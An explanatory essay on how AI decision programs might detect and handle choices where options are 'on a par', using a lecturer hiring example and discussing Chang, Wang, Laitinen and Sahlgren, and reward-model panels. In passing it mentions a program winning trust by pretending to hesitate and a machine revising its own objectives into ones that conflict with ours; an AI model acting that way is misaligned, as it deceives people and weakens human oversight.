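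A program that leaves Maya and Tom unranked still has to do something. It could ask the hiring committee, pick a candidate at random, or revise its own objectives until one candidate ranks higher. It first has to detect that the choice is hard, for example by comparing how several reward models rank the two.

### Stop and ask

In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang accepts that machines will make choices for people, as banking algorithms already do with mortgages. People already take part in some of these decisions, for example when a person must launch an autonomous weapon or sets the weights on a program's criteria. Chang adds that the machine should recognise when two options are on a par. It then "should halt its processing and await human input", as Wang quotes from the chapter.

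An ordinary ranking program can output that Maya is better, that Tom is better or that they are equal. Chang's framework, the Parity Model, adds a fourth possible output, "on a par". According to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, a recruitment system built this way would flag the choice, and the hiring committee would then clarify which values matter most. The committee's answer would decide this appointment and change how the algorithm ranks later candidates.

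One simple way to model that change is to narrow the range of weights. If the committee commits to teaching, the weight on research might run only from 0.4 to 0.45. Tom then beats Maya at every weight, with or without her prize, and the program won't flag a similar pair next time.

Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes lead a project at Oxford to build such systems. Their team includes Kit Fine, whose mathematics of approximate differences can represent parity. The UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists the project among 20 chosen from over 300 applications for seed grants of up to £200,000. It was to last one year and use simplified "toy" models. The team is also prototyping an app in which a language model helps people with personal choices. The app assesses whether a choice is hard, goes through the values at stake and prompts the user to make a commitment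 that could settle it. The team doesn't seem to have published results yet, so it's unclear how reliably a program can tell that two options are on a par, or whether committees choose better when it does.

There is a good reason to flag hard choices even if neither candidate would be a mistake. In Cherwell's February 2026 interview *Ruth Chang*, the journalist suggested that a machine that ignores parity would go wrong only in hard cases and decide well in most others. Chang replied by comparing the machine to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor and marry a particular person. Each choice may be fine, but a child who always follows their advice becomes the person the parents wanted. A department that always uses a weight of 0.52 on research faces a milder version of this problem. It will hire people like Maya every time, and after ten appointments it may have become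 a kind of department that its members never chose. This concern has much less force for a single appointment.

### Who should commit?

Designers could avoid the interruption by building a commitment into the program. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022), object that a program with a built-in preference for teachers no longer recognises the choice as hard. They also doubt that designers have the standing to commit for other people. Someone who designs a faulty voting machine has power over the result but lacks the voters' authority to decide it.

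Laitinen and Sahlgren add that commitments can create new hard choices. A department that has committed to Tom over Maya may later have to choose between Tom and a stronger version of Maya. On Chang's theory, however, a commitment can decide a choice only where the other reasons don't, so it can narrow the range of weights but can't extend it. Any choice that is hard after the commitment was therefore already hard before it. For example, an applicant who scores 9.5 for research and 4 for teaching is neither better nor worse than Tom with weights from 0.4 to 0.45, but this was also true with weights from 0.4 to 0.6.

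A bigger worry is that a committee that commits to a value after seeing the names can choose whichever one favours the person it likes. Tom's friends, for example, might choose teaching because it favours him. The committee could prevent this by committing before applications arrive, but Laitinen and Sahlgren think that hard choices come up one at a time and that nobody can settle them all in advance.

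The people who design the program also face hard choices. Some use value-sensitive design, a method Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed for identifying the values of everyone a technology affects and building them into the product. Critics say it lacks a proper way to resolve conflicts between those values. Parity could help by letting designers first rule out the worse options, then ask for a commitment to one of the rest, which are on a par. For example, they would reject an unsafe nuclear reactor regardless of survey results, but could use a survey to choose between a very secure reactor and a very sustainable one.

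As a rule of thumb, the people a design affects should make the commitment. Each user might choose how much a news feed exposes them to opposing views, but if the feed affects the whole of society, the public or its government might have to decide. For the lecturer's post, this rule would give students a say as well as the committee. The two-stage method seems sensible, but it isn't obvious that a majority preference in a survey amounts to a commitment.

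### No time to ask, or too many questions

Asking a person is impractical when a machine has to choose quickly. Wang's example is a self-driving car, which selects a path at every time step by minimising a weighted sum of costs for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Handing every hard choice to the driver would defeat the purpose of automation and could be dangerous. The same problem may soon arise for Chang's approach in a military setting. Oxford's Faculty of Law describes an early-stage project, led by Bryce Goodman, to build algorithms that recognise the hard choices senior commanders face in war games and in the field.

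People can sometimes make the hard choice earlier, when they choose the rule the machine will follow. Wang describes research on how far donated livers should travel. Sharing them over a wider area gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but it means longer journeys, which can harm the organs. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies and recorded deaths, differences between regions and transport distances for each. They ruled out any policy that was worse than another on some measures and better on none, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. The chosen policy then ranks patients automatically whenever a liver becomes available. Regulators could choose a car's trade-offs in a similar way, before it goes on the road.

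Hiring is slower, but there could still be too many flags. A hundred applicants make 4,950 pairs, and if a tenth of those are hard, the committee gets 495 flags. Its members would probably start clicking through them without much thought. A careless click is no more of a commitment than a coin toss, and it may be less fair, because it can favour a familiar name. The program can avoid most of this by flagging only choices that affect who gets the job. If a third applicant is better than both Maya and Tom, the committee doesn't need to know that Maya and Tom are on a par.

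### Toss a coin

A random choice takes no time and gives both candidates a chance. Suppose many universities use the same program, with a weight of 0.52 on research. Whenever Maya and Tom are the top two applicants, Maya gets the offer, although she is no better than Tom. If each university tosses a coin instead, Maya and Tom each get about half the offers. Wang mentions speed, low cost and perhaps fairness as advantages of choosing at random. Laitinen and Sahlgren also think it is worth considering whether a robot could treat both options as good enough, toss a coin and move on.

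Chang, as before, objects to this when options are on a par. In "Human in the Loop!", she contrasts parity with uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness. In those cases, she thinks, the relation between the options always permits a coin toss. (Her rule seems too generous about uncertainty. A committee that is 80 per cent sure Tom is better usually has a good reason to hire him.)

A program that followed Chang's rule would have to know why neither candidate is better. It could toss a coin if Maya and Tom were incomparable, but if they were on a par, it would have to ask a person. It can't work out which is true from the range of weights from 0.4 to 0.6, because the same range can represent parity, incomparability or vagueness.

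However, Chang's objection allows random choice for reasons other than the merits of the options, such as saving time when a car has half a second to choose a path. Fairness across many employers is plausibly another such reason, since it doesn't depend on how Maya and Tom compare as lecturers. The objection therefore doesn't rule out random choice in the cases where it is most useful.

Wang thinks that what a machine should do when options are on a par depends on what is at stake. Tossing a coin to choose between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona seems entirely appropriate, but it seems wrong for Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother and going to war. Appointing a lecturer falls somewhere in between.

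### Why two standard methods miss hard choices

Both asking and tossing a coin require the program to detect that the choice is hard. Wang argues that current AI agents can't do this, and calls this inability the Identification Problem. Wang calls two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equal. Designers usually handle several objectives with a weighted sum or a Pareto set, and Wang thinks both fail.

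A weighted sum always gives a ranking or a tie. With equal weights, it gives Maya and Tom the same score, as it did plans A and B.

A Pareto set includes both Maya and Tom, because neither dominates the other, however the committee weighs research against teaching. If a point for research were worth exactly as much as a point for teaching, Maya and Tom would be equal. If teaching counted double, Tom would be better. Both would be in the set in either case. Wang's most extreme example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. A Pareto set would include both options, because each offers something that the other doesn't.

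Wang thinks this failure matters for three reasons:

- Blockage: designers who want a machine to respect several values often have no correct set of weights to give it. Even if all ethicists agreed that no exact weights were correct, the machine would still act as if some were.
- Untrustworthiness: if Sartre's student had found his choice easy, we would suspect that something was wrong with him, and we may feel the same about a machine that never finds a choice hard.
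- Unreliability: data about people's choices don't show whether they preferred what they chose or picked it arbitrarily.

The blockage problem is the most serious of these, because it would remain even if designers had perfect data. The argument about trust is weaker, since a program could win people's trust by pretending to hesitate. Wang concedes that people have long let ordinary software choose for them without expecting it to recognise hard choices. The problem has become more pressing because AI systems are often more general and less closely supervised than such software.

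Wang goes too far in concluding that no agent designed as an optimiser can identify hard choices. An agent can maximise a reward for flagging them correctly, and Wang's own solution is built from optimisers.

### A panel of reward models

Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights. Each represents one permissible way to trade the objectives against each other, an idea Wang takes from Hájek and Rabinowicz. If all the models score the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If they all score the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If they rank the options differently, the choice is hard.

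| Choice | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya or Tom | Tom | Tie | Maya | Hard |
| Maya with the prize, or Tom | Tom | Maya | Maya | Hard |
| Maya with the prize, or Maya without it | With | With | With | With the prize |
| Tom, or someone with the same ratings | Tie | Tie | Tie | Equal |

This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and the panel gives the same results for the treatment plans. A larger improvement can settle the choice. If Maya's teaching score rose from 4 to 5.5, she would beat Tom at every weight.

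Wang presents this as a conceptual sketch, doesn't test it, and expects it to be slower and use more computation than a single model. For weighted sums, the extra time and computation could be small, because the models at the two ends of the range are enough.

Choosing the range is the harder problem. With her prize, Maya beats Tom at any weight above about 0.47. If the reasonable weights start at 0.46, the choice is still hard, but if they start at 0.48, Maya wins at every reasonable weight. So the designer needs to know quite precisely where the range starts.

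Training several models on different samples of past hiring decisions and flagging a choice whenever they disagree would detect uncertainty about the weights rather than parity between the candidates. With more data, the models would come to agree and the hard choices would no longer be flagged, even though the candidates hadn't changed. Wang stresses this difference when comparing the panel with robust optimisation, a technique for guarding against error when a correct set of weights is assumed to exist but isn't known. Using the weights that different committee members favour has a similar flaw, because two members can disagree while each is sure who is better.

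The committee could instead try to state which weights it considers reasonable, or the designer could infer them from the committee's answers to sample cases. The committee must then be allowed to answer that it is undecided, because forced comparisons can hide the conflict within one person that Flanigan and Si describe. But an undecided answer may only mean that someone wanted more information.

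The edges of the range are probably vague too. It would be strange if 0.4 were a reasonable weight and 0.399 were not. A designer could allow for this with two ranges, a narrow one of clearly reasonable weights, say 0.48 to 0.52, and a wide one that includes every borderline case, say 0.4 to 0.6. Maya and Tom are then clearly a hard choice, because who wins depends on the weight even within the narrow range. Once Maya has her prize, the choice is a borderline case, because she wins throughout the narrow range but not throughout the wide one.

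But the edges of the narrow range are vague too, and so are the edges of any further ranges we add. The designer can still pick a cut-off by deciding how many needless flags are as bad as one missed hard choice. This is good enough for a hiring system, as long as nobody mistakes the cut-off for a sharp line between hard choices and easy ones.

### Can a language model recognise a hard choice?

If someone describes Maya and Tom to a good language model, it can explain that each is better in one respect and that neither is clearly better overall. Wang accepts this but denies that the model has identified a hard choice. In Wang's view, the model is imitating a decision-maker by predicting text, not choosing between real options or pursuing the committee's objectives. Developers could in theory train it to predict which choices people find hard, but Wang doubts they could collect reliable labels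 and thinks such predictions would be very different from deliberating about the choice.

The argument about role-play proves too much. A careers adviser can recognise that a client faces a hard choice without sharing the client's aims or having to make the choice. For a program that flags choices for a committee, it is enough to sort them correctly, and researchers can test that. The model should:

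- call the choice between Maya and Tom hard, with or without her prize;
- prefer Maya with the prize to Maya without it;
- call two identical applications equal;
- ask for more information if Tom's teaching record is missing;
- choose Tom once the department has committed to teaching.

A model that finds something to say for both sides of every pair would fail this test. Researchers would have to use new cases, because a model could have learned from its training data that Sartre's student is a standard example. Wang is right that behaviour alone can't prove that two options are incommensurable, rather than equal or uncertain. But this is also true of people, and we still think they can recognise hard choices.

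A more practical worry is that a model may describe a conflict well and then settle it the same way every time. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compared how people and 23 frontier models chose between conflicting values in ten scenarios. In seven of them, most of the models' choices matched those of the human majority. That majority was between 52 and 74 per cent of people, but the models chose the same side 87 to 99 per cent of the time. (These figures leave out choices that flipped when the options came in a different order.)

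The models' choices therefore showed little sign of how divided people were. This doesn't prove that the models missed any hard choices, since people can disagree even when each of them is sure. But it suggests that developers shouldn't rely on what a model writes about a conflict. They should give a hiring system the option to flag a choice, and check that the system uses that option.

### Letting the machine decide what matters

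The remaining response is for the machine to resolve the choice itself. Wang defines resolving a hard choice as coming to prefer one option through deliberation that changes the agent's own objectives. Picking an option at random, or applying a fixed set of weights, doesn't count. If Sartre's student decides to fight after thinking it through, he also changes what kind of person he is.

Wang calls the difficulty of doing this the Resolution Problem and knows of no technology that lets AI agents revise their objectives the way people revise their desires. Some systems can modify their own reward models, but only under learning rules that people designed for their own purposes.

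Wang sees several reasons not to build such machines, even if they become possible. A machine that can change its objectives might adopt ones that conflict with ours, and its decisions would be harder to trace and explain. People may also want to keep certain trade-offs for themselves. But some choices may have to be made too fast for a machine to ask a person, and may be too serious for a coin toss. Wang also suggests that choosing at random partly releases an agent from responsibility, because the choice no longer depends on the agent's internal states. So if we ever want to hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, which Wang calls a big "if", the agents may have to resolve those choices themselves. Wang doesn't reach a verdict on whether to build them.

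The argument from accountability isn't very convincing. A committee that tosses a coin is still answerable for deciding to toss it and for choosing which candidates to include. And Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome gaps in responsibility, and that making them possible is one advantage of autonomous machines. He may be right about some tragic choices, but this would be little comfort to a rejected applicant who wants an explanation.

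Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots can't resolve hard choices by committing, because they have no will to exercise and no personal authority. A promise gives the person who makes it a new reason to act, but a robot's choice doesn't create such reasons. Chang agrees that machines can't commit for us. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang said in a February 2025 talk that a machine might predict how a person would commit, but that its values would differ from the person's if the person never actually made the commitment.

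Even a machine that could commit might not be able to help the department. A human recruitment consultant who cares deeply about teaching has a will, but can't give the department a new reason to hire Tom just by committing to teaching. That commitment would have to come from the department, or from someone it has authorised. So making machines more autonomous wouldn't by itself solve the problem when they choose on someone else's behalf.

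### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow the norms of their role instead of trying to satisfy people's preferences. They accept that a single reward can work for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are willing to settle the trade-offs. For a general assistant, they suggest asking what a good assistant would do. A good assistant would recognize that some choices are hard, give people as much information as possible to help them choose, and not take sides about which option is best. They think current training methods already work partly this way, because the people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge them by standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness, not by what they personally want.

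In the department, a program with this role would rule out the clearly weaker applicants, explain how Maya and Tom differ, and leave the choice to the committee.

Wang replies that the norms of a role can conflict too, and that some of these conflicts will be hard choices. Suppose the program should respect the committee's judgement but also fill the post before term starts. If the committee can't meet in time, neither norm obviously comes first.

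Wang is right that replacing preferences with norms doesn't get rid of hard choices. But the norm of not taking sides determines what the program should do about Maya and Tom without ranking them, which a single score can't do. The department can also settle the conflict over timing in advance, for example by instructing the program to wait for the committee until a certain date and then toss a coin.
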